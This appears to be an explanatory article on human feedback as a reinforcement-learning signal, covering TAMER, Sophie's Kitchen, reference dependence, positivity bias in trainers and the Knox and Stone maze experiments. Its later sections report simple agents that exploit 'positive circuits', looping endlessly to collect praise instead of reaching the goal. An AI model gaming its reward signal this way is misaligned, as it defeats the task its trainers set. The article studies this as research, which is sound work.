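# Reference dependence and positivity bias in human feedback to learning agents

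## Human feedback as a training signal, and two ways it departs from a fixed reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that makes decisions) learns by trial and error from numbers that score its behaviour. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces these numbers. For many tasks nobody can write a good rule, but almost anyone can tell good behaviour from bad by watching, so researchers have looked for ways to let people score the behaviour themselves. The person who does this is called the trainer, and the approval or disapproval they signal is called evaluative feedback. It can be a button press, a slider value, a rating, spoken praise or a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer.

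The easiest way to use human feedback is to treat it as a fixed reward, so that the same action in the same situation always earns the same number. Human trainers depart from this in two ways. They tend to judge an action against what they expect of the agent or what it did before (reference dependence), and to praise more than the behaviour warrants (positivity bias). How much either tendency matters depends on what "good" represents in the learning algorithm.

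Knox and Stone (2009) reported one of the best-known experiments of this kind in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Nine people each trained a program to play Tetris. While one piece fell, the trainer could judge where the previous piece had landed. Trainers pressed "p" for positive feedback or "n" for negative, pressed repeatedly to make the feedback stronger, and could also press nothing. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines a game on average. The other methods compared cleared five or fewer at that point, although some of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

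Suppose a trainer presses "p" twice after a piece lands. The program receives the number 2, and its designer must decide what that number measures.

### Rewards, values and advantages

A hypothetical delivery robot at a junction illustrates the basic terms. The robot's *state* is its situation, here being at the junction. Its *actions* are the things it can do in that state, here taking the left, middle or right corridor. A *reward* is the number that follows an action. The left corridor gives 2 immediately; the middle gives 0, then 10 one step later; the right gives 0, then 16 one step later. The run then ends. The robot's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an action in each state. Currently, it goes left 80 per cent of the time, takes the middle corridor 20 per cent of the time, and never goes right. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much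 later rewards count. At 0.5, a reward of 10 one step away counts as 5, while at 0 only the next reward counts.

Q(s,a) is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With a discount factor of 0.5, the middle corridor has a Q of 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. V(s) is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the current policy's average in that state. For the middle corridor, it is 5 − 2.6 = +2.4.

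If the robot improves until it goes right 90 per cent of the time and takes the middle corridor otherwise, V(s) rises to 7.7.

| Corridor | Reward now | Reward a step later | Q(s,a) | Advantage at first | Advantage after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | −5.7 |
| Middle | 0 | 10 | 5 | +2.4 | −2.7 |
| Right | 0 | 16 | 8 | +5.4 | +0.3 |

The middle corridor is worth 5 throughout, yet its advantage changes sign.

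### Four readings of one key press

Researchers have treated a key press as one or another of these quantities, and each choice leads to a different algorithm. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) call interpreting the signal correctly one of the main challenges for machines that learn from it.

Under the *reward reading*, a press is an ordinary reward, and the agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of presses. An action is then good if it earns praise or leads to states where praise is easy to get. Designers who used this reading often discounted future rewards steeply. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found discount factors as low as 0.7 and 0.75 in earlier systems of this type, whereas work with programmed rewards rarely uses factors below 0.9.

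On the *score reading*, the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when grading it with a press. The agent therefore has nothing to add up and takes the available action with the highest score.

In the *label reading*, feedback is only a judgment that an action was right or wrong. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed this reading with Advise, an algorithm that treats feedback as direct labels on the policy. Advise allows for mistakes by assuming that the trainer labels an action correctly with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" give Δ = 2 and a probability of 0.64/0.68, about 94 per cent.

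Finally, on the *comparison reading*, a press means that the action was better than what the agent usually does, so feedback estimates the advantage. The COACH algorithm uses feedback this way.

The readings can disagree about the same presses. Suppose the trainer pressed "p" twice whenever the robot went left, at a time when it kept driving into walls, and later pressed "p" once when it tried the middle corridor. Under the score reading, left scores 2 and the middle scores 1, so the agent keeps going left. Under the comparison reading, the single press means that the middle corridor is better than the robot's present habit, so the robot should shift towards it. Under the label reading, both corridors are correct and differ only in their number of labels. Under the reward reading, the better choice depends on what the trainer presses further down each corridor.

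The boundaries between the readings are not fully settled. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) classified Advise under labels and Knox and Stone's Tetris algorithm under reward. Their 2021 survey moved Advise to reward and the Tetris algorithm to value. The second change is mostly one of wording, because with a discount factor of 0 an action's Q value is its immediate reward. The substantive question is whether the agent adds up later feedback.

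In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) built a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect a learner to maximise reward or to treat feedback as a comment on its action. Teachers would behave differently under each expectation, and the results of two experiments favoured the comment interpretation. This is evidence against the reward interpretation, but it does not show whether the feedback is a score, a label or a comparison, since all three are comments on an action.

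### How TAMER learns from key presses

The Tetris program ran on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the standard example of treating feedback as a score. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest prediction. It ignores future feedback because, Knox and Stone argue, an attentive trainer weighs the long-term effects of a move before pressing the key.

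The algorithm must first match each press to the action it was about. This is easy in Tetris, where the program places less than one piece a second. Knox and Stone also had nineteen people train a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley, a standard test called Mountain Car. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. TAMER therefore spreads the credit for each press over recent actions, based on how long people take to react. For the car, Knox and Stone assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every value equally likely. If a press arrives just as a time step ends, the step just finished gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

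TAMER then uses regression, which fits a function to examples, to predict the trainer's feedback. It describes each state and action by a list of numerical features and predicts feedback as a weighted sum of them. After each press, it subtracts the prediction from the actual feedback and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For example, if it predicted 0.2 and the press is worth 1, the error is 0.8, and the prediction for similar moves rises a little. If the trainer presses nothing, the 2009 algorithm skips the update, since the person may have looked away or stopped training because the agent is good enough.

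Then the agent looks at its new state, predicts the feedback for every available action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and repeats. Only the order of the predictions affects its behaviour, so the predicted values can all be wrong as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer's feedback does. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, also describe how to turn an ordinary reinforcement learner into TAMER by setting the discount factor to 0, replacing the reward with the trainer's feedback, always taking the action with the highest estimated value, and making no update when the feedback is zero.

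TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, so it relies on punishment for much of its exploration. Knox and Stone argue that a good trainer punishes an unwanted action until its predicted feedback drops below that of some other action, which the agent then tries. If the trainer is reluctant to punish, the agent loses that exploration and may get stuck on the first action that earned praise.

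Treating feedback as a score can also fail outright. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy if the trainer reports only immediate reward. At the junction, such a trainer would give 2 for left and 0 for the other corridors, so the robot would always go left.

### Reference dependence

Feedback is reference-dependent when it depends on the gap between q, how good the trainer thinks an action is, and b, the reference point, which is the level of behaviour the trainer judges the action against. In the simplest version, feedback = q − b, so the same action can earn praise or blame depending on b.

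Reference dependence comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their 1979 prospect theory, people judge outcomes mainly as gains or losses from a reference point, and much less by the final state. Someone who earned 40,000 would welcome a salary of 50,000, while someone who earned 60,000 would be disappointed by it. In the theory, losses also weigh more than equal gains. If this carried over to trainers, blame would be stronger than praise, which is the reverse of positivity bias.

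At least three things could serve as a trainer's b, and they give different results when the action being judged is taking the middle corridor, worth 5.

*The agent's past behaviour.* If the robot has mostly gone left, its average is 2.6 and the middle corridor earns +2.4. This kind of feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with the agent's current policy even when the action stays the same. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the trainer cannot see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the agent.

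Trainers can also judge an agent against what someone told them to expect. For example, MacGlashan and colleagues told people before training that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at its task. A trainer who has heard that the robot normally scores 5 gives the middle corridor 0, regardless of the robot's recent performance, at least until experience overrides the description.

A trainer can judge an action against the standard they aim for. If that standard is the right corridor, worth 8, the middle one earns −3. Instructions can also set the standard. Knox and Stone had their Mountain Car trainers drive the car themselves until they knew what a near-optimal run looked like, and warned them that reaching the goal was not enough. A trainer who judged only against the best possible action would never praise anything, because the best action itself would score 0.

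A fixed standard does not make feedback policy-dependent, because −3 remains −3 however the robot changes. But standards may change. Knox and Stone conjectured that trainers expect more for the same praise as the agent improves. They had not tested this, but they chose a regression method that could adapt to such changes. TAMER can adapt by updating on new feedback, but its model does not represent why the feedback changed, so when the trainer's expectations rise, it lowers its estimate of the action's value.

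### Positivity bias

Positivity bias is a trainer's tendency to give more or stronger positive feedback than the behaviour warrants. It can take at least three forms. With a *constant upward shift*, the trainer adds the same amount to every judgement. With *weakened blame*, the trainer praises accurately but criticises too mildly. With *withheld blame*, the trainer praises good actions but gives no signal after bad ones.

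| Feedback the behaviour warrants | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant upward shift of 2 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Blame weakened by half | +3 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Blame withheld | +3 | +1 | no signal | no signal |

Shifting all feedback upwards turns mild blame into praise but preserves the differences between actions' scores. Weakening blame leaves it negative but shrinks some of those differences. If trainers withhold blame, their feedback no longer distinguishes small mistakes from large ones, and the effect depends on how the learner handles silence. The 2009 version of TAMER learns nothing when the trainer doesn't press a key. In the 2014 version, which Knox and Stone call VI-TAMER, each action starts with a label of 0 and enters the model whether or not the trainer presses a key, so silence pulls the prediction towards 0.

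It is hard to check whether feedback is more positive than the behaviour warrants. Knox and Stone (2014) use a simpler measure, the ratio of positive to negative feedback, which they call reward positivity. A high ratio is weak evidence of bias, since a competent agent deserves more praise than blame. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes an earlier TAMER study in which feedback became more skewed towards praise as the robot's performance improved, but an unbiased trainer's feedback would do the same. Instructions also affect the ratio. Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers read or heard a suggestion to punish more and praise less until the program did what they wanted.

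Both biases, a shifted expectation and an inflated scale, push many judgements the same way, so they do not average out. Random errors, such as a tired trainer sometimes hitting the wrong key, do average out over many presses, and the C in Advise stands for mistakes of this kind. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) treats bias and random error as separate problems in live feedback. Its example of bias is a trainer who rewards an agent for exploring early in a search task and penalises the same exploring later. Fatigue and lapses of attention come under random error.

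Positivity bias is a tendency in the person giving feedback, so it also differs from the psychological finding that people learn more from good news than from bad, which is about how the recipient uses information. For example, a learner might revise a belief by 30 per cent of the error after a pleasant surprise but by only 10 per cent after an unpleasant one.

Reference dependence and positivity bias are hard to tell apart from ratings alone. Suppose feedback is q − b, where q is the quality of the agent's action and b is the quality the trainer expects. A trainer who expects 2 points less then gives the same ratings as one who adds 2 points to everything. High ratings could therefore come from either low expectations or a generous scale. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change what the trainer expects while keeping the agent's action the same.

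## Sophie's Kitchen and later counts of praise and blame

One of the earliest measurements of how trainers divide their feedback between praise and blame came from a video game in which people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. Earlier designers had let people control an agent's reward and assumed they would use it as the algorithm required. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested that assumption with 18 trainers in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006).

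### The cake-baking experiment

The robot, Sophie, stands in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another one. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray, which all start on the shelf. This small kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), a doctoral thesis that grew partly out of the game, lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. Sophie carries the bowl to the table, fetches the flour, eggs and spoon one at a time, mixes the batter, fetches the tray, fills it and puts it in the oven. A mistake such as putting the eggs in the oven ends the attempt, and Sophie starts again.

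Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimate of Q(s,a) for every action in every state, on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterwards. After each action, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state the action led to, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate for any action available there. The discount factor γ was 0.75. The learning rate α, which scales each change to the estimate, was 0.3.

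Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the trainer sends +0.8 when Sophie picks up the flour. The estimate for picking up the flour rises to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The next time Sophie turns towards the shelf, the estimate for turning rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.054, even if the trainer sends nothing. (The example leaves out the game's penalty of 0.04 for every state before the cake is finished.) This is the reward reading of feedback, because praise spreads back to the actions that led up to it.

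Trainers sent feedback by dragging the mouse up to make a green bar (positive) or down to make a red one (negative). The length of the bar set a value between −1 and 1. Sophie did not wait for feedback, and if two messages arrived during one action, only the later one counted. Trainers could also click on an object to show that a message was about that object. The learning algorithm ignored this detail, which the researchers collected only to see what people meant.

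According to the instructions, trainers could not tell Sophie what to do and could only send feedback. Trainers rated their own experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so many of them were not novices. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked. The experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone and paid them between $5 and $10 depending on the result. Seventeen of the 18 trainers succeeded.

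On average, 69.8 per cent of a trainer's rewards were positive, or about 2.3 messages of praise for each message of blame. Thomaz and colleagues first attributed this to Sophie's improvement, reasoning that a better robot deserves more praise. They then looked at the first quarter of each session, when Sophie was still far from baking a cake, and found that most trainers already gave more praise than blame. Knox and Stone later gave the number as 16 of the 18 trainers.

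### Why trainers might praise so much

Thomaz and colleagues suspected that trainers were trying to motivate the robot. Several trainers said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback, and people may also feel bad about punishing a character on a screen. If trainers meant some of their praise as encouragement, an algorithm that treats it as a rating of the last action will overrate that action. Thomaz and colleagues planned a version of the game with a separate channel for encouragement, so that trainers could encourage Sophie without also rating its last action.

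Trainers may also have given up on blame because it seemed to do nothing. A Q-learning agent responds to a punishment by lowering one number, and then carries on. Its response to praise is just as invisible, but a trainer who punishes an action is waiting for the robot to stop, and one who praises it is not. Many of the same trainers also clicked on objects early in the session but later stopped, explaining that the object messages "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the algorithm treated those messages like any others.

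Trainers' attempts to guide Sophie may also have added to the praise, although Thomaz and colleagues reported guidance as a separate finding. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet used it, so the trainer could only have meant "use this next". For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object messages were about the object Sophie had last used. Q-learning credits such a message to the action Sophie has just finished. If Sophie has turned towards the shelf and the trainer praises the bowl, the estimated value of turning goes up, and the estimated value of picking up the bowl does not change.

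In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to accept guidance, and it learned significantly better with a second group of trainers. Guidance can also be negative. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER that accepts feedback on what a robot is about to do, and gives the example of a child and a dog who receive strong disapproval before they have done any harm. Guidance shifts the count towards praise only if trainers point out the right next step more often than they warn against a wrong one.

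### Later counts

Knox and Stone added up each trainer's positive and negative feedback in two earlier sets of TAMER training sessions, 27 from Tetris and 19 from Mountain Car. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback, and one Mountain Car trainer gave equal amounts.

The results of a new experiment in the same 2014 article were less one-sided. Knox and Stone had 42 people train a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze, and varied the robot's discount factor between groups. Two-thirds of the trainers gave more praise than blame. With a discount factor of 0, as in TAMER, all ten trainers did. At 0.7, close to Sophie's setting, five of eight did. At 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more blame than praise.

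At those high settings, generous praise can keep the robot circling instead of heading for the goal, so its trainers often had reason to punish it. They may also have noticed which key had an effect. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the robot barely responded to reward and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Thomaz and colleagues suspected the opposite about Sophie's trainers, and this trainer's comment makes their suspicion more plausible. How much people praise an agent seems to depend partly on how it responds to praise.

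### Does good behaviour simply earn praise?

How much praise a fair trainer would give depends on how often the agent acts well. Let g be the share of the agent's actions that are good, p the chance that the trainer praises a good action, and n the chance that the trainer punishes a bad one. If the trainer never praises bad actions or punishes good ones, then on average

praise / blame = g p / ((1 − g) n)

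A fair trainer, with p equal to n, would produce the same 2.3 ratio of praise to blame as Sophie's trainers if the robot acted well 70 per cent of the time. A trainer who punished mistakes half as readily as they praised successes would produce it if the robot acted well only 54 per cent of the time. We therefore can't infer much from the ratio without some idea of g.

Looking at the first quarter of training helps, because g should be lowest then, but it does not settle the question. Thomaz and colleagues did not report what share of Sophie's early actions deserved praise, and even a robot wandering around the kitchen does some sensible things, such as picking up the flour.

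In the Tetris sessions, eight of the trainers in Knox and Stone's recount had programs that could not clear ten lines a game, and many of these programs averaged less than one. All eight trainers still gave more praise than blame. Most of the programs' moves were probably not good by any ordinary standard of Tetris, but the trainers may have used a lower standard and praised a piece for landing a little better than the last one. That would be reference dependence, but the totals are not enough to distinguish it from generous scoring in general.

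In the maze experiment, every robot that never reached the goal had received more praise relative to blame than any robot in its discount-factor group that did reach it. Excess praise probably caused some of those failures, but the trainers kept giving it as they watched the robots fail.

Experimenters can also fix g in advance. In *Well done, Robot!*, Reichenbach, Bartneck and Carpenter (2006) had 25 students name or count objects on a screen with a partner. They told each student that the partner was another person in one round and Aibo, Sony's robot dog, in the other. In both rounds, the partner got 20 per cent of the answers wrong in one set of tasks and 40 per cent wrong in another. Students could award plus points after a partner's right answer and minus points after a wrong one, and the researchers divided the number of awards by the number of chances to give them.

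Aibo received praise for a larger share of its right answers than the human partner did (p = 0.014), but the researchers found no difference in punishment. Both partners were right equally often, so better performance cannot explain the extra praise. Reichenbach and colleagues think the students expected little of the robot and were pleasantly surprised. This is plausible, since the researchers had told the students beforehand that the task would be much harder for a robot. If so, the extra praise again depended on a reference point, in this case the students' low expectations. But the students may also just have liked the robot dog, and only five of them believed they were playing with a real robot.

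Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008) report a similar pattern in a smaller study, *The carrot and the stick*. Its 12 participants tended to praise lifelike robots more strongly and punish them less often than human or computer partners, but the overall differences were not statistically significant.

Reichenbach and colleagues conclude from the Aibo result that robots that learn from people should give more weight to praise than to punishment, because expectations affect praise more. The opposite advice seems at least as reasonable, since punishment is the better guide to how well the robot did if the trainer's expectations affect only praise. But the study had 25 participants, so finding no difference in punishment is weak evidence that expectations don't affect it.

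### A pilot study with cute and plain robots

Jessica Eggers, Angela Dai and Matthew Gombolay also controlled how often the robot failed in the 2025 pilot study for *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*. They wanted to know whether people praise a robot more when it looks cute. Fourteen people watched recorded attempts by a robot arm to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target area. The robot's face was a tablet that showed large eyes in the middle for one set of four attempts and smaller eyes higher up for another. In each set, two attempts succeeded or came very close, and two clearly failed. People could press "p" or "n" at any time during an attempt.

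As intended, people found the large-eyed face cuter than the plain one, rating them 4.0 and 2.79 out of 5. The average ratio of praise to blame was 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plain one.

If each attempt had earned one key press, a fair trainer would have had a praise-to-blame ratio of 1. Both ratios are well above 1, which suggests that people lean towards praise even when half of what they see is failure. The comparison is rough because people pressed keys throughout each attempt, and a failed attempt can start with a good reach for the toy. Averaging the ratios also exaggerates the lean. If one person gives four times as much praise as blame and another does the reverse, their ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.1 even though the two cancel out. Individual ratios in the pilot varied a lot, with standard deviations of 2.26 and 1.23.

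The pilot weakens one explanation for the praise, that people stop blaming a robot when it ignores their blame. The attempts were recordings, and people knew that their feedback would only be used later, so they had no reason to expect the robot to respond. Many seemed to sympathise with it, and encouraged it during the session or said that it "is trying his best".

The effect of cuteness itself remains unproven. The difference between 2.65 and 1.71 had a p-value of 0.061. If the face made no difference, about 6 in 100 studies of this kind would still show a gap at least this large in favour of the cute robot, and the usual cut-off is 5 in 100. The test was one-tailed, meaning that it counted only differences in the predicted direction. A test for differences in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.12. Eggers and colleagues say in their results that they cannot confidently support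 the hypothesis, but they claim a statistical effect in their conclusion.

The robot's gripper also stopped working for some participants. Participants rated the first robot they saw higher overall than the second, whichever face it had. Eggers and colleagues suspect that participants used the first robot as a baseline for the second.

### Treating blame as a request to undo

If trainers seldom give blame, a designer can try to learn more from each instance of it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), argue that negative feedback is about what the agent should do next as well as what it has just done. Praise for picking up the eggs means that Sophie was right to pick them up, while blame means that she was wrong to and usually also that she should put them back.

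They built this into Sophie's Kitchen. When a trainer sent a message below −0.25, Sophie lowered its estimate for the last action as before, then reversed the action if it could, by turning back, putting down what it had picked up, or picking up what it had put down. It could not reverse the use of one object on another, such as adding eggs to batter. After milder blame, it chose its next action in the usual way.

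Thomaz compared the two versions with 97 people who played the game online.

| Average per training session | Ordinary Sophie | Sophie with undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |

The undo version failed 37 per cent less often and needed 21 per cent fewer actions to bake its first cake. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the drop in failures before the first success, but the drop in total actions was not (p = 0.095).

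Thomaz and colleagues had also hoped that a visible reaction to blame would make praise and blame more balanced. The comparison measured only how well Sophie learned, so it doesn't show whether trainers blamed the undo version more. The undo response also doesn't correct for excess praise, because Sophie has no cue to reverse a bad action if the trainer praises it or says nothing about it.

### Flipping praise at random

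Eggers and colleagues tried to correct the praise itself with Stochastic TAMER, a modified version of TAMER. The algorithm keeps a score for the trainer and lowers it when the trainer praises an action that is poor according to the task's programmed reward. Once the score drops below a threshold, the algorithm randomly turns some of the trainer's praise into blame, and it does so more often the longer the score stays low.

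They tested it in Wumpus World, a small grid with holes, a monster and a treasure, and set the share of positive feedback themselves. When half of the feedback was positive, the modified version earned more reward than ordinary TAMER, and its total reward was positive by the sixth attempt. When two-thirds was positive, ordinary TAMER never did better than −18. The modified version did better but did not get above 0 in ten attempts. With ideal feedback, the two versions performed identically.

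If the algorithm flips praise from +1 to −1 with probability f, the average signal is 1 − 2f, or 0.4 at f = 0.3. Deserved and undeserved praise are weakened equally because the algorithm flips praise at random. The occasional −1 probably helps by making TAMER try something else when the trainer is reluctant to punish.

The main limitation is that the trainer's score depends on a programmed reward, which is usually missing when people train an agent by hand. If a designer has one, the agent could learn from it directly, or the algorithm could use it to correct only the undeserved praise.

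A designer could perhaps measure a trainer's generosity on a practice task with a known reward and apply the same correction to a task whose reward is unknown. That would work only if people were about equally generous in both. The maze trainers gave less praise when their robots did badly, and the students praised Aibo more than a human who did equally well, so a correction measured with one agent may be wrong for another.

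## Agents that collect praise and never finish the task

Generous praise does the most harm when an agent adds it up over time. Suppose a robot is learning to walk along a corridor to a door, and each attempt ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the door and nothing for a step back. A robot that walks straight to the door collects only a few points, but one that steps forward and back forever averages 0.5 points a step, and its total grows without limit.

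A positive circuit is a loop of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in feedback. Earlier researchers had encountered such loops when they added bonuses to programmed rewards. Knox and Stone connected them to human praise and to tasks where reaching the goal ends the feedback.

### How much praise the goal would need

A loop that earns an average of c a step, followed forever, is worth about

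c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. At 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 a step is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. At 1, the later terms never shrink, so the sum is infinite. Reaching the goal has only a finite value, however much the trainer praises it, so an agent that maximises the undiscounted total never goes there.

When the robot is one step from the door, it can go through, or it can step back and start looping, which is worth 0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ²). To get the robot through the door, the trainer has to reward the last step with more than that.

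| Discount factor | Praise the last step must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 |
| 1 | no amount is enough |

In Knox and Stone's maze experiments, a key press counted as 1 and a step lasted about 0.8 seconds. At a discount factor of 0.99, the trainer in the corridor would have to press the reward key 50 times in less than a second. The trainer could instead punish each step back as strongly as they praise each step forward, so that the loop's total is zero. But they would have to do this for every loop in the task, and Knox and Stone doubt that people would find it natural.

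An agent with a discount factor of 0 avoids the problem because it considers only the immediate reward. It compares +1 for stepping forward with 0 for stepping back, and steps forward until it reaches the door. The low discount factors in earlier systems may have protected them too. With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, a loop that earns 0.5 a step has a total discounted reward of only 2.

### What a constant shift does

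Suppose a trainer adds the same amount, k, to every judgement. Over T steps, this adds

k + γk + … + γ^(T−1)k = k(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

to the agent's total. The effect on behaviour depends on whether the task ends. In an *episodic* task, the agent's attempt ends at the goal, and nothing that happens in the next attempt counts towards the last one. T is then the number of steps the agent takes to finish, so a positive shift adds more to a slow policy than to a fast one. A *continuing* task has no end. T is infinite for every policy, so every policy gains the same k / (1 − γ) and their order stays the same.

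For example, the shortest route through a maze might be 19 steps. A fair trainer gives 10 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step, while a generous one adds 0.5 to every reward. In the continuing version, the robot returns to the start each time it reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values from the start are as follows.

| Policy | Episodic, fair trainer | Episodic, generous trainer | Continuing, fair trainer | Continuing, generous trainer |
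|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 19 steps | 8.3 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 98.0 |
| Reach the goal in 39 steps | 6.8 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 71.0 |
| Never reach the goal | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |

The generous trainer reverses the order of the three policies in the episodic version but not in the continuing one. A negative shift has the opposite effect in an episodic task. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that it encourages the agent to end each attempt as quickly as possible.

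Real trainers don add the same amount to everything. The trainer in the corridor makes a different error, withholding blame, but a continuing version of the task would help there too. A robot that keeps walking to the door earns about 1 per step, compared with 0.5 for one that steps back and forth. But if a trainer is more generous toward some wrong actions than toward the right ones, the agent can still learn the wrong route.

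### Nineteen stored trainers and a car

Knox and Stone tested these ideas in six experiments. In the first, they reused the feedback from their 19 Mountain Car trainers. They fitted a model to each person's feedback, froze it, and used its predictions as the reward for a new agent. The agent learned from each model at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1, with 4,000 attempts at each. An attempt stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

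The agent ended up with the worst possible score under all 19 models when the discount factor was 1, and under 18 of them when it was 0.99. With a discount factor of 1, it usually drove well for a while, then got worse quickly. Knox and Stone watched the car under five of the models, and each time it kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

Under every model, the car earned more predicted feedback per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, so the problem was the agent's objective rather than its ability to maximise it. The experiment's main weakness is that the original trainers had taught agents with a discount factor of 0, and they might have given different feedback if they had seen the car going round in circles.

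### VI-TAMER and the maze

To let trainers react, Knox and Stone needed an agent that could plan ahead while a person was still teaching it. They built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of the trainer with value iteration, a standard planning method. The agent has a map of the task, so it knows where each action leads. For each state s, it repeatedly calculates

V(s) ← max [R̂(s,a) + γV(s′)]

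where R̂(s,a) is the feedback it predicts for action a, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the available actions. It then takes the action with the highest value of R̂(s,a) + γV(s′). With a discount factor of 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER behaves like TAMER.

The maze had only 30 squares, and the agent updated all of them about 40 times during each step, so its plans were close to the best possible for the feedback it had received. If it failed to reach the goal, poor planning was unlikely to be the cause.

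Knox and Stone recruited trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each trainer first steered the robot, a green "Kermitbot", to water, then practised training it, and then trained it for real. Knox and Stone instructed the trainers to use reward and punishment to teach it to find the water as fast as possible. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

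The robot's success rate fell as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone plotted the success rates without giving the numbers, but their group sizes and significance tests imply that the robot reached the water all five times for ten of ten trainers at a discount factor of 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. The success rate was significantly lower at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at 1 (p = 0.0006) than at 0.

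Because the maze was small, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's feedback for positive circuits. They found at least one in the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers. A single positive circuit is enough to let an agent collect net praise endlessly, and half of the trainers who gave more blame than praise had still created one. The seven trainers without one all gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of blame. None of these seven had trained a robot with a discount factor of 0, so all ten robots with that discount factor learned to reach the water from feedback that contained a positive circuit.

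The ratio of praise to blame tended to fall as the discount factor rose, with a rank correlation of −0.54 across all trainers and −0.76 among those whose robots reached the water at least once. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises.) Knox and Stone suggest that high discount factors exclude generous trainers from the successful group, because their robots fail, and also make trainers harsher. That exclusion can only explain why the correlation is stronger among successful trainers. Knox and Stone assigned discount factors at random, so the correlation across all trainers probably comes from how people reacted to what their robots did.

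Based on these two experiments, Knox and Stone suspected in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that a discount factor of 0 would be best for most episodic tasks. They had not yet tested a task with its ending removed.

### Sending the robot back to the start

For the third experiment, Knox and Stone made the maze task continuing, so the robot returned to the start whenever it reached the water. Its plans now included the feedback it could earn on the next trip, so reaching the goal no longer meant an end to praise. They had 107 people train this version, with the same five discount factors.

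Far-sighted learning now worked. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot reached the water five times within 300 steps for 19 of 23 trainers, the best rate of any group. It did so for 14 of 20 trainers at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The lower rate at 1 is not very surprising, because without an ending or discounting, every policy that keeps earning praise has an infinite total reward, and the agent has no sound way to compare such policies. The difference between 0.99 and 1 was not quite significant (p = 0.057), and no other pair of groups came closer to significance.

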